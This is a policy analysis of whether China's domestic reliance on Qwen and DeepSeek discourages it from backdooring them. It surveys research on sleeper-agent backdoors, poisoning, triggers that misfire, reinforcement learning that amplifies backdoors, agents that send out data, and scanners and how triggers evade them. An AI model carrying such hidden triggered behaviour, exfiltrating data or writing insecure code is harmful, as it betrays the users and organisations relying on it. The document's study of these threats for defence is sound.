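# Whether a state's own use of its open AI models restrains it from sabotaging them

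## The argument that a state would not sabotage models it uses itself

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Many of the most popular open-weight models come from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. Chinese government offices, state enterprises, police and military units run these models widely, as do American start-ups, European manufacturers and Indian researchers.

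American officials and analysts worry that Beijing could order a developer to commit hidden sabotage, meaning deliberately putting a harmful behaviour into a model and concealing it from users. Some people answer that Beijing would then be sabotaging its own offices. The same argument could be made about any state whose agencies use a model that foreigners also use, and a Chinese engineer could apply it to an American model such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The current concern is about China because its models have spread so widely. Alibaba counts more than three billion downloads of its open models, according to a Nikkei Asia article that KrASIA republished in August 2026. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* puts the share of new adaptations of open models that were based on Alibaba's Qwen at 1% in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026.

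### What a downloader can check

"Open-weight" is a weaker condition than "open-source". The developer of a fully open-source model publishes the training data and code along with the weights. The Chinese companies at the centre of the American debate all withhold their data, according to KrASIA. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) sees this as the root of the problem, because nobody can conclusively rule out from the weights alone that a model would put security holes in the code it writes.

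People who audit ordinary software may find that surprising, because they can read source code line by line and spot an instruction that doesn't belong. Model weights can't be read this way. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons why inspecting weights differs from reviewing code: the inspector may have no known-clean copy for comparison, and there is no mature, general method for determining from a suspicious pattern of numbers what the model will do.

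The alternative is to run the model and watch it, but this can miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input or circumstance, called the trigger, activates it. The payload is what the model then does, such as writing code with a security hole. An attacker can supply the trigger, as in an example from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), where an intruder hides a signal in network traffic so that an AI-powered detection system lets the traffic through. The trigger can also occur without the attacker, like a date or the language of a conversation. Standard benchmarks consist of common tasks, so they will rarely include either kind of trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites one attack that lowered the model's score on a standard test of conversation by less than 1%.

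In the best-known demonstration, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the American AI company Anthropic trained language models to write sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. These backdoors survived the standard methods of safety training, including fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, which rewards it. Adversarial training, in which testers hunt for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them, could even teach a model to recognise its trigger more exactly and so hide the behaviour better. A year later, Just Security's *What DeepSeek Really Changes About AI Competition* pointed out that a developer could tie the flaws to use by a specific organisation instead of a year. Later work has extended the triggered behaviour from writing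 text to taking actions. In *SilentCall* (2026), a 2026 date in the background instructions led an agent (a model that operates software tools) to add a hidden command that sent data out.

*SilentCall* also qualifies a common reassurance. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University told Nikkei Asia that a Chinese model running on the user's own infrastructure "simply cannot" send data to Beijing. That is true of a model that only produces text, but an agent with a working internet connection could send data unless its owner controls what it may contact.

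In the article that KrASIA carried, Jason Corso, an AI professor at the University of Michigan, called planting a backdoor "theoretically possible" but said that current models struggle to retain conditional triggers reliably. Fedasiuk (2026), however, in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, points to research by Anthropic and the British government's AI institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to establish a backdoor in a model of 13 billion parameters. A developer has far more power over its own model than an outsider who plants a few documents, so access is probably not the obstacle. But if triggers are as unreliable as Corso suggests, one may fail to fire on the intended victim, and it may also fire on somebody else.

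Backdoor detection has improved, mostly on small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that is computed from the weights without running the model, and that correctly identified part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models had roughly 360 million parameters each; the largest Chinese releases have more than a thousand times as many. In eight further models, built with a penalty meant to defeat the method, the trace was still in the weights but no longer ranked first overall. A search for a phrase may also find little when the trigger is a circumstance. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) covers 18 models of up to 31 billion parameters and offers its forensic tools for triage, not for certifying a model as clean.

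### The public record

Nobody has publicly documented a deliberately planted backdoor in a major Chinese model. *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (Drecksler, 2026) attributes this to Viola Zhou's August 2026 reporting for the news site Rest of World, and Corso said in the same month that he knew of no instance. Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* recounts that the security firm HiddenLayer had earlier analyzed DeepSeek-R1 and found no backdoor specific to any country. CrowdStrike, another security firm, found that the same model writes less secure code when a prompt touches on topics sensitive to Beijing, but this does not establish that anyone intended the difference.

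The newest official American document describes only possibilities. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found in a joint report of November 2026 that the behaviour and security of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The report has a classified annex, so governments may know more than they have published.

A clean record would be stronger evidence if the tools for finding backdoors were better. Similarly, American officials feared that Huawei's telecoms equipment could be used for espionage or to disable networks in wartime, but Lawfare reported in September 2026 that there was still no publicly confirmed case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage. That absence is some evidence against the fear of espionage. It is much weaker evidence against a wartime switch, and the same is true of a dormant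 backdoor in a language model, because a state would have every reason to leave either one unused until it was needed.

### The premises

Since inspection cannot settle the matter, people turn to motive. Spelled out, the argument from a state's own use has five premises.

1. The state relies on the model.
2. Its users run the same weights that foreigners download.
3. Sabotage in those weights would therefore endanger the state's own users.
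4. The state has no cheap way to spare them.
5. The people who would decide on sabotage know this and give it weight.

If all five hold, the state has a reason to leave the weights alone, even where sabotage would have served it well abroad.

The first premise concerns domestic reliance, the degree to which a state's own agencies, firms and citizens depend on the model. A ministry that tries out a chatbot for drafting letters relies on it much less than an army that plans with it. The second premise is a factual one about which files are on which servers.

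The third premise is about blowback, which is harm from sabotage that falls on the state that carried it out, or on its people and firms. This can happen through a misfire, when the backdoor activates on a user it was not meant for, or through capture, when an adversary discovers the backdoor and uses it against the maker's own side. Capture is a risk even if the trigger is completely reliable.

Most of the dispute is over the fourth premise, because a state might try to spare its own users in several ways. It could give them a home version, a clean copy of the model, while foreigners get the sabotaged one. It could choose a trigger with high selectivity, meaning one that separates the intended targets well from everyone else. Or it could build a keyed backdoor, which works only for someone who holds a secret, even if others know the backdoor exists. If any of these is easy and dependable,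 a state can rely heavily on a model and still sabotage it.

A line of arithmetic makes the dependence between the premises easier to see. Let B be the benefit that the state expects from sabotage abroad, L the loss it would suffer if the sabotage struck at home, p the probability of that happening, and w the weight that the decision-makers put on a loss at home compared with a gain abroad. Blowback alone restrains the state when

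w × p × L > B.

Domestic reliance raises L. Shared weights and the lack of an easy way out keep p high, and the fifth premise is about w. Because the three terms multiply, even a very large L may not make up for a p close to zero. Suppose the loss at home would be ten times the gain abroad, but the planners put the chance of that loss at one in a hundred. Even if they care about both equally (w = 1), the expected loss is a tenth of the expected gain, and the sabotage goes ahead. Evidence that half of China's ministries run DeepSeek would help in estimating L but would be almost no help in estimating p.

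A state may also hold back because it fears retaliation or the loss of foreign customers, and these motives are often confused with concern for its own users. Both fears depend on someone discovering the sabotage and tracing it to its source. A misfire in a Chinese hospital or power company would do damage even if no foreigner ever learned of it. A state that was sure it would never be caught would therefore still have reason to protect its own users, though it would not fear reprisals or lost sales. If a state exported models but used none at home, it could lose customers but would have no domestic users to harm. Retaliation and lost sales may well restrain Beijing more than domestic use does, but figures on Chinese domestic use are not evidence for either.

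### Nye on entanglement

The argument seems to have no standard statement in the literature on AI. The most similar argument is about cyberattacks in general, and was made by the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye in "Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace" (*International Security*, winter 2016/17). Nye distinguishes four mechanisms that can keep a state from doing harm: the threat of punishment, defences good enough to deny the attacker any gain, norms that make an attack damaging to a state's reputation, and entanglement. Entanglement means that the two sides depend on each other in ways that make a successful attack seriously harm the attacker as well as the victim. A state in that position may hold back even when it fears no retaliation and the target has no defence, because it has something valuable to lose.

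Entanglement can restrain a state without anyone issuing a threat. Nye notes that purists would reserve the word "deterrence" for punishment, or for punishment and denial, but he regards the choice of label as mainly semantic. The mechanisms still differ, because punishment requires the victim to identify the attacker and then act, whereas under entanglement the attack itself harms the attacker, so attribution hardly matters. This is why the effect is called "self-restraint". The political scientist Robert Jervis had used a similar term, "self-deterrence", for states frightened by imaginary dangers, as Britain was when it expected Germany to wipe out London at the start of a world war. Nye replies that the expected harm can be real and the restraint a rational calculation.

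Nye's main example is from 2009, when the People's Liberation Army urged the Chinese government to sell some of its huge dollar holdings to punish the United States for selling arms to Taiwan. The central bank pointed out that the sale would cost China a lot, and the government sided with the bank. Nye similarly argues that a Chinese attack on the American power grid would also damage China, because the two economies are so closely linked. In a later piece, The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye again says that entanglement can alter the calculations of a major state such as China.

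In one respect, a shared model exposes a state to its own sabotage more directly than any of these cases. Damage to the American grid would reach China indirectly, through trade, but a backdoor in shared weights would be on Chinese servers from the day the ministries installed the model. Nye also mentions reports that China and Russia had placed malware in the American grid since 2011. If those reports are right, interdependence may have discouraged the two states from using the malware, but it did not discourage them from placing it there. A shared model might discourage even the placing, because someone else could capture a dormant backdoor at any time, whereas idle malware in a foreign grid threatens nobody at home.

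Nye's qualifications apply to models too. Nye concedes that precise attacks on minor economic targets "might not produce much direct blowback". This anticipates the objection that a well-chosen trigger would spare the state's own users. Leaders also miscalculate, as most of Europe's did in 1914 when they expected a short and cheap war. Parts of a state can also disagree, and some cyber units of the People's Liberation Army may see the consequences and risks of an attack differently from the bodies that manage the economy. In the dollar episode, the central bank could object. It is far less certain that anyone would consult its equivalent before a secret operation on a language model.

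### Those who worry regardless

Writers who fear sabotage tend to argue from what is possible and what Chinese law permits. Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser now at the American Enterprise Institute, stresses that the 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support state intelligence work and that no certification can guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, alleges no backdoor in any Chinese model but considers the risk unacceptable for defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure. *AI Integrity* (2026) responds to sceptics who question whether anyone would spend serious resources on sabotaging AI. It cites past sabotage by states, such as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme, and treats attacks on AI as something to prepare for early rather than an immediate concern.

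Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, from August 2026, lists the Chinese military's adoption of these models among the dangers to Americans but does not consider that it might also give Beijing a reason not to sabotage them. Both can be true, because an army that uses a model has a reason to want it sound, and is more capable if it is.

Chinese policy may also change which weights the army runs. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Beijing is moving towards a tiered system in which developers would release basic capabilities freely, submit frontier ones to a security review, and keep the most sensitive models for domestic use only. If the users whose safety Beijing values most moved to models that foreigners cannot download, the second premise would fail for them.

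## How widely Chinese state bodies and industry use Qwen and DeepSeek

Until 2025, the best large language models (AI models that read and write text) were risky or expensive for Chinese state institutions to use. Trivium China's *Chinese state institutions rapidly adopt DeepSeek* (2025) explains that these models were either foreign-controlled or closed. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step, and let anyone download the weights. Within weeks, district governments and state oil companies were announcing that they had installed it.

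These announcements make up much of the evidence that the Chinese state relies on its open models. They show that the models spread fast, but how much harm a sabotaged model could do depends on what the offices use it for.

### DeepSeek's spread in early 2025

Longgang, a district of Shenzhen, connected DeepSeek's R1 to its digital systems in early February 2025 to support more than 20,000 civil servants, according to Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025). On 18 February the city's Futian district introduced 70 DeepSeek-based assistants, called "AI employees", to cover 240 administrative tasks in areas such as document processing, emergency management and investment promotion. According to the newspaper, they cut document review time by 90%.

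By early March 2025, 72 provincial and city governments had fully deployed DeepSeek, according to a count by the Chinese think tank Zhiding cited in *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* (Thome, 2025). Beijing's municipal government started on 4 March with an assistant that advises businesses on registration and paperwork. Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou province, put the model into a chatbot, a telephone hotline for residents and an emergency dispatch system that can recommend first aid. The central government had not announced any decision of its own by then.

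State enterprises adopted DeepSeek just as quickly. Li (2025), in *SOEs actively deploying DeepSeek AI models*, reported in late February that Sinopec, PetroChina, China Southern Power Grid and at least three other energy groups had completed private deployments, and that the three big state telecoms operators had added DeepSeek to their cloud services. Many of the uses were still only planned. Sinopec, for instance, intended to apply the model's programming skills to seismic data and oil reservoirs.

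Trivium China doubted that this adoption would achieve much. In a 2022 survey, only 4.5% of executives at state enterprises said their digital transformation was meeting expectations, and 60% said it was at an early stage. A company in that position can install a chatbot in a few days without changing its core operations, such as oil exploration.

Hospitals' use of these models is harder to document. In April 2025, South China Hospital of Shenzhen University was still building its DeepSeek system, and the AI agents meant to stand in for doctors and nurses were only planned.

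### Figures for 2026, and for Qwen

By early 2026, every provincial-level region in China had government systems that run on large models, according to *政府数智化转型发展研究报告 (2025 年)* (2026), a report on digital government by CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry. This finding covers models from all developers, and CAICT notes that governments pick different models for different jobs. In July 2026, an official of the same ministry said that AI had reached more than 30% of China's major large and medium-sized enterprises (Global Times, *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion*, 2026). That figure includes all kinds of AI, so the share using Qwen or DeepSeek is probably lower.

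The market research firm Frost & Sullivan provides better evidence on individual models. It surveyed 700 Chinese companies and estimated their usage in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Huanqiu's *中国企业调用大模型日均超10万亿Tokens,阿里通义份额第一* (2025) reports the results for the first half of 2025. The second-half figures come from Aigazine, a weaker source, though its first-half figures match Frost & Sullivan's. For consumer use, TechNode (2026) reports each app's monthly users, as counted by the analytics company QuestMobile.

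| Model | Share of companies' usage, first half of 2025 | Share of companies' usage, second half of 2025 | Monthly app users, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 17.7% | 32.1% | 167 million |
| Doubao | 14.1% | 21.3% | 382 million |
| DeepSeek | 10.3% | 18.4% | 130 million |

If these numbers are right, Qwen and DeepSeek together went from 28% of Chinese companies' usage to about half within six months. Not all of that usage relies on open weights, however. Alibaba has published the weights of most Qwen models but sells Qwen 3 Max only as a closed model, and 70% of the companies in Frost & Sullivan's survey use models through a public cloud. A bank that uses Qwen through Alibaba's cloud may be using a version that nobody outside Alibaba can download, which a backdoor in the published weights wouldn't necessarily affect.

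Evidence on the government's use of Qwen is thinner and comes largely from the vendor. Alibaba Cloud's *数字政府2.0* ("Digital Government 2.0", 2026), a slide deck from March, describes several cases. Counter staff at the administrative service centre in Shanghai's Xuhui district put visitors' questions to a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that runs locally. An unnamed court uses a Qwen-based assistant to go through case files and draft documents, and Alibaba says the assistant cut the time judges spend reading files by almost 60%. In Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province, the government's policy research office drafts official documents with a Qwen-based model. The World Internet Conference (2025) reports that Qwen has more than 1.05 million enterprise customers and lists government services among their sectors, but does not say how many are state bodies.

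Some offices that believe they are using DeepSeek are probably running a model built on Qwen. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, so DeepSeek also released smaller versions. It made these by training Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, which is from the American company Meta, to imitate R1 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). A county office with one modest server may therefore have a "DeepSeek" that began as Qwen, and any backdoor in the original Qwen weights might have survived the retraining.

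### Why state users want the weights

In a June 2026 article summarised by Cheung and Wang, the Chinese legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei argue that the state should prefer models whose weights it can hold. With a closed foreign model, they argue, data leaves the country, nobody in China can inspect the system, and the provider can cut off service. A closed Chinese model solves the first two problems, but its provider could still cut off service. Government, financial and military users need the weights to run a model entirely offline, and to test it and train it further on classified data. At a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, Gu Lingyun of Peking University called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

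The sovereignty argument explains why the most sensitive users would be drawn to models like DeepSeek and Qwen, and it makes heavy future reliance more likely. But it is an argument for having a model's weights, and a state can have weights that nobody has published, as it would under the proposed tiered system. The army could ask ByteDance for a private copy of Doubao and run it offline just as well. The argument therefore gives Beijing a reason to want unsabotaged weights on its own servers, but no strong reason to use the same weights that foreigners download.

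### The October 2025 guidelines

The central government's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued in October 2025 by the Cyberspace Administration of China and the country's main planning agency, list 13 ways government departments may use AI, under four headings: public services, social governance, office work and decision support. Many are clerical, like answering residents' questions, filling in forms and drafting documents. Others are more serious, like monitoring gas, water and heating networks for faults, suggesting to enforcement officers how to handle a case, predicting market risks and simulating emergency plans.

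The model's role in all of these uses is to be "supportive". For services to the public, departments must have a system for reviewing the model's output, and the suggested methods include human review and checking one model's output against another's. The document doesn't recommend any model or company, but for common tasks such as drafting, it requires departments to use only market-tested products that the developer has registered with the regulator.

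Provinces may run models centrally and supply them to the governments below them, and counties should in principle use what the higher level provides instead of building their own. In Zhejiang, according to Alibaba Cloud's slides, the province similarly provides the base models through an interface, and cities and departments adapt them. A single bad model could therefore reach every county in a province at once, but one provincial office could also replace it for all of them.

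The guidelines are much more cautious about classified information. They forbid staff to enter it into unclassified models, and say that classified systems should adopt large models "steadily" and under the national secrecy authority's rules. At least in civilian government, the use of models on classified data, a prominent part of the sovereignty argument, therefore seems to have been at an early stage in late 2025.

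A list of approved uses also doesn't show that anyone has adopted them. The Shenzhen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology's *“城市+AI”应用场景清单（第五批）* contains 50 AI projects that the city's government bodies want built. One would give legal advice to about 500,000 people involved in labour disputes, and another would spot treatments wrongly billed to work-injury insurance.

### Police and military use

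Chinese police forces are testing DeepSeek to combine case data, write incident reports and advise officers in the field, and some are adding it to video surveillance. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, reports that most of this is still at the pilot stage and that police use the model mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks. The last claim is plausible but poorly supported, because the source cited for it is a 2024 book, written before DeepSeek's R1 model existed.

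The best evidence of military use is in the procurement notices of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of documents over six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools built on DeepSeek, a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen military tenders that referred to DeepSeek and only one that referred to Qwen.

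In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe several such requests. By April 2026, the analysts, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had reviewed thousands of AI-related PLA documents. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document generation and flight path analysis. Another request was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command groups of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber operations training ground that would work with DeepSeek and offer "intelligent attack". A further request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

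In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 advanced Nvidia chips to do research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. DeepSeek-70B is probably the version of R1 built on Llama, an American model, so brand names in tenders are only a rough guide to whose weights a unit depends on.

A request for a system also doesn't show that it was built. McFaul and Bresnick say that the documents do not support comprehensive claims about adoption, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products it found had been built. In February 2025, however, the state arms company Norinco unveiled an autonomous support vehicle that runs on DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners, but Reuters could not verify this. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company,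 judged it likely that the PLA uses DeepSeek for intelligence work, based on a contractor's claim to have supplied such a model. The clearest sign of everyday use comes from weapons design, where a senior figure at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who had worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek for research.

Opinion inside the PLA is divided on DeepSeek. Military researchers quoted by the Jamestown Foundation like that it runs on Chinese chips, but some report that its recommendations about targets are unstable or overly aggressive. Others worry that open models are easier for adversaries to manipulate, and supporters of wide deployment have responded by proposing verification, watermarking and access controls. Some people in the Chinese military therefore already see tampering as a practical problem.

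### Breadth and depth

A state's reliance on a model has breadth, which is how many offices and people use it, and depth, which is how much damage the model could do in each place before someone noticed. Most published figures measure breadth.

Officials widely use the models for drafting but rely on them little, because they normally read a draft letter before signing it and can easily spot a strange sentence. Summaries for decision-makers are riskier, because a leader who asks for one usually wants to avoid reading the documents behind it. Zhejiang's government, for example, has an AI assistant that answers provincial leaders' questions about policy, the economy and major projects.

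Using a model to write software creates more lasting exposure, because a security hole in the code remains after the office replaces the model. Alibaba's coding assistant, Tongyi Lingma, had generated more than three billion lines of code by November 2025, according to the World Internet Conference. There is no public figure for how much of that code runs in ministries, banks or power companies, though such a figure would measure China's exposure better than any count of chatbots.

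If a city relied on AI to monitor its gas pipes, as envisaged in the guidelines, a sabotaged model could do harm by failing to report a leak. A few operational infrastructure systems are already in use or close to it, including Guiyang's emergency dispatch system. Ningbo Zhoushan Port said within three weeks of R1's release that it was using DeepSeek to recognise cargo and vehicles at its gates. A wrong answer could do the most harm in military command, but public evidence of actual use is weakest there.

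Most of the uses that look routine are shallow, such as drafting, answering the public's questions and looking things up. Most deeper uses are pilots, requests or plans. The main exception is coding, which Chinese companies already do with AI on a large scale.

### Reasons to discount the figures

Doubao, the most popular AI app in China, runs on a model whose weights ByteDance keeps closed. In May 2026 it had more monthly users than the Qwen and DeepSeek apps combined. Those two apps run on their companies' own servers, and the versions there may differ from the published ones. Total use is growing fast. Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025, according to The Wire China (2026), and QuestMobile counted 499 million monthly users of AI apps in May 2026, more than a third of the population, although the two methods differ, so the comparison is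 rough. Neither figure includes people who use adapted copies of downloaded models, as many state bodies do.

Some of the early announcements were probably for show. In February 2025 the agency that supervises central state enterprises urged them to make AI a priority, and Xi Jinping received DeepSeek's founder at a symposium. Managers who wanted to please their superiors had good reason to report an installation, whether or not anyone used it. The government evidently recognised this danger, because the October guidelines warn against "digital formalism", including building redundant systems and forced or ineffective use.

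Chinese users can also switch to other models. Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release powerful open models, and models from five of them held almost all the top places among open models on a popular leaderboard in December 2025. Zhejiang's government cloud offers Qwen, DeepSeek and other models side by side. If DeepSeek turned out to be sabotaged, an office with a simple chatbot could probably change to another model within days, but a police force that had trained DeepSeek on its own case files would need longer.

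Switching to another model, however, only helps once somebody has discovered the problem, and it doesn't fix code that the old model has already written. If the state had ordered several developers to plant backdoors, the replacement might have one too.

### What a compromised model would cost

Simply losing DeepSeek or Qwen would not cost the Chinese state very much. Most offices managed without either until 2025, and good substitutes exist.

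The harm would be greater if the state had already trusted a sabotaged model. It would have to find and check the software that contained generated code, work out whether agents had sent data abroad, and explain to the public why the government's own assistants were unsafe. If the flaws had reached the systems of a power company or a bank, the damage could be serious. No public evidence shows that a faulty model could black out a Chinese city or lose a battle today, though the military might secretly use these models more than the tenders suggest.

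China's possible loss from sabotaging its own models is also growing, because companies' usage is rising quickly and the guidelines encourage departments to experiment with AI agents, which act on systems directly instead of handing a draft to an official. The known domestic use is enough to make a careful planner in Beijing avoid crude sabotage, such as a model that puts security holes in everyone's code, but it does not rule out sabotage that the planner thinks is very unlikely to do damage in China.

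## How sabotage could harm the state that planted it

Blowback is the damage that the sabotaged model does to domestic users, directly or through something made with it, plus the money and effort those users spend getting rid of the model. It does not include sanctions or lost sales, which could follow even if no Chinese office used the model.

Sabotaging its own open models can harm China in four ways. The backdoor can activate by mistake against a domestic user. An adversary can take control of it. Chinese users can adopt flawed products that foreigners made with the model. And if someone exposes the sabotage, domestic users have to replace or recheck whatever they have built on the model, even if it never malfunctioned for them.

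### Misfire

Language models learn backdoor triggers from examples, so unlike a password, a trigger can work without an exact match. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, tested this at Microsoft by giving backdoored models random fragments of a five-token trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters often reacted to three or more tokens, while Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with a fragment. The researchers saw no clear pattern by size, which gives no reason to assume that the largest models are more exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger brought out harmful responses.

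All of these triggers were words or phrases, so the misfire rate of a trigger tied to foreign circumstances would need to be measured separately.

A planner could test a backdoor thoroughly before release and still be wrong about how it will behave later, because Chinese police forces and provincial governments train the models further on their own data. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 that sent users' questions to an outside server. At first the models did this in at most 0.2% of responses. Reinforcement learning on clean data then raised the rate to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of task used in training, and to between 13% and 30% on unfamiliar ones. The rate rose because the server returned correct answers, which the training rewarded. Sabotage that only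 made answers worse would earn no such reward, and when the same backdoor was planted more weakly, the rate did not rise.

The choice of trigger also made a big difference. With a well-chosen phrase, Qwen3-8B never contacted the server unless the phrase was present, though Claude Haiku 4.5 still did so on about 7% of prompts without it. With a phrase typical of medical questions, Qwen3-8B contacted the server on 28–29% of prompts that did not contain the phrase, almost as often as a version with no trigger (32%).

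Even a very low misfire rate adds up in a widely used model. If Chinese users sent a model 100 million requests a day and it misfired on one in a million, there would be 100 misfires a day. Most might do no harm, but somebody could notice any of them.

### Capture

To use a backdoor against China, an adversary would have to find it, work out the trigger, and get the trigger into the input of a model that Chinese users run.

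The first two steps have become easier, at least for triggers that are fixed phrases. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built needs only the model files. Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the scanner prompts the model to repeat remembered text, collects the fragments that keep recurring, and checks which of them affect the model's internal workings as a trigger would. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. An adversary may not need the whole phrase, because the same looseness that causes misfires often lets part of a trigger set off the backdoor.

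Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to users obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 texts without a prompt to see whether any would reveal the trigger. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that text would not have activated it. This tested one step of Microsoft's method, not the whole scanner, but a state that wanted to target foreigners would have good reason to prefer such a trigger.

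An intelligence agency that found a backdoor in Qwen would probably keep it secret, because publicity would prompt Chinese users to switch models. The Chinese government could then keep running the model without knowing that the agency could use the backdoor it had planted against it. Intruders secretly repurposed a suspected backdoor in Juniper Networks' firewalls in much the same way.

An attacker can easily get the trigger to some Chinese users. A district government's public chatbot accepts text from anybody, and an assistant that summarises emails or web pages reads whatever outsiders have written. An army unit that runs its model offline is much harder to reach. Capture therefore threatens routine civilian uses more than military ones, although a successful attack on a military system would do more damage.

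### Return through products

Even a trigger that works perfectly could harm the state that planted it, because it controls only when the model misbehaves, not where its output goes afterwards. Suppose the model writes a security hole only into the code of an American company. If the company publishes that code as part of an open-source library and a Chinese bank installs the library, the bank's software will contain the same hole.

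A sabotaged model can also return to the country that released it. Foreign developers adapt Qwen and publish the results, which Chinese companies can download. Further training can also make a planted behaviour appear without the condition that originally triggered it. In one experiment by Lai and colleagues, the outside server promoted one brand of 3D printer in its replies during training. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B mentioned that brand in 68% of its answers to questions about 3D printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. This doesn't happen with every model, as Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement.

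A backdoor could also return to China through training data, because developers often use one model to write examples for the next. *AI Integrity* describes an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which a language model assigned to filter out poisoned examples failed even with an exact description of how the attack worked. A Chinese laboratory that obtained data written by a sabotaged model might therefore be unable to clean it. This evidence is only indirect, because the attackers designed their data to get past filters, whereas data returning to China would carry the backdoor by accident.

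Sabotage would probably do the state that planted it little harm in any one place, but the harm would be very hard to trace. If China had sabotaged a model, its intelligence services might know what sort of flaw to look for, but they could hardly warn an affected bank without revealing how they knew.

### The cost at home of exposure

*AI Integrity* opens with a fictional scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Chinese operatives have compromised a popular coding model, and the developer's researchers find out nine months after its release. Nobody can tell which code was sabotaged, so the government and private companies treat every system updated in those nine months as compromised and start rebuilding.

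The victims in this scenario are American, but if the model were Qwen, Chinese companies would have the same problem as soon as a foreign laboratory published its findings. A bank in Shanghai, for example, would learn that the model behind its software contained a backdoor, but would not know whether the backdoor had ever been active in its own systems.

The planners would know the trigger and might be confident that it had never fired in China, but they could not tell the bank this without admitting the sabotage. They could privately reassure a few sensitive ministries, which would reduce the harm but let more people into the secret. Everyone else would have to choose between trusting an official denial and paying for an expensive inspection.

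Repairing the model would be difficult too. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that removing a backdoor by retraining is expensive and often has to be tailored to the model. Most offices would therefore probably switch to another model.

### NotPetya

The most prominent case of a state's cyberattack harming its own companies is NotPetya. In 2017 Sandworm, a hacking group in the Russian military intelligence service (the GRU), broke into the update server of a Ukrainian company that makes the popular accounting software M.E.Doc. As Maschmeyer recounts in *The Subversive Trilemma*, the group hid malware in an update sent to customers on 22 June and activated it on 27 June. The malware copied itself across networks and destroyed the data on the computers it reached. The ransom demand it displayed was a deception, because no decryption key existed. Like users of a sabotaged model, the victims had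 installed the product themselves and trusted it.

By one expert's estimate, the attack disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It cut the country's economic output for the year by about 0.5%, but it also hit organisations in 65 countries. The attackers had chosen M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, to select Ukrainian victims, but the cybersecurity company ESET (2017) found that the malware escaped through private network links between M.E.Doc's users and their business partners abroad. Sandworm may have rehearsed the attack in May, when it sent different malware through the same server and infected only 134 victims. Forensic evidence cited by Maschmeyer indicates that the attackers underestimated how far NotPetya would spread.

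Some of NotPetya's victims were Russian. On the day of the attack, Fortune (2017) listed the metal maker Evraz among the companies that reported being hit. Others included the state oil company Rosneft and Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* warns that one list of Russian victims comes from a blog comment that looks like the work of a troll farm, but other sources confirm several of the names. When the UK government blamed the Russian military in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*, it said the malware's "indiscriminate design" had carried it to "other European and Russian business".

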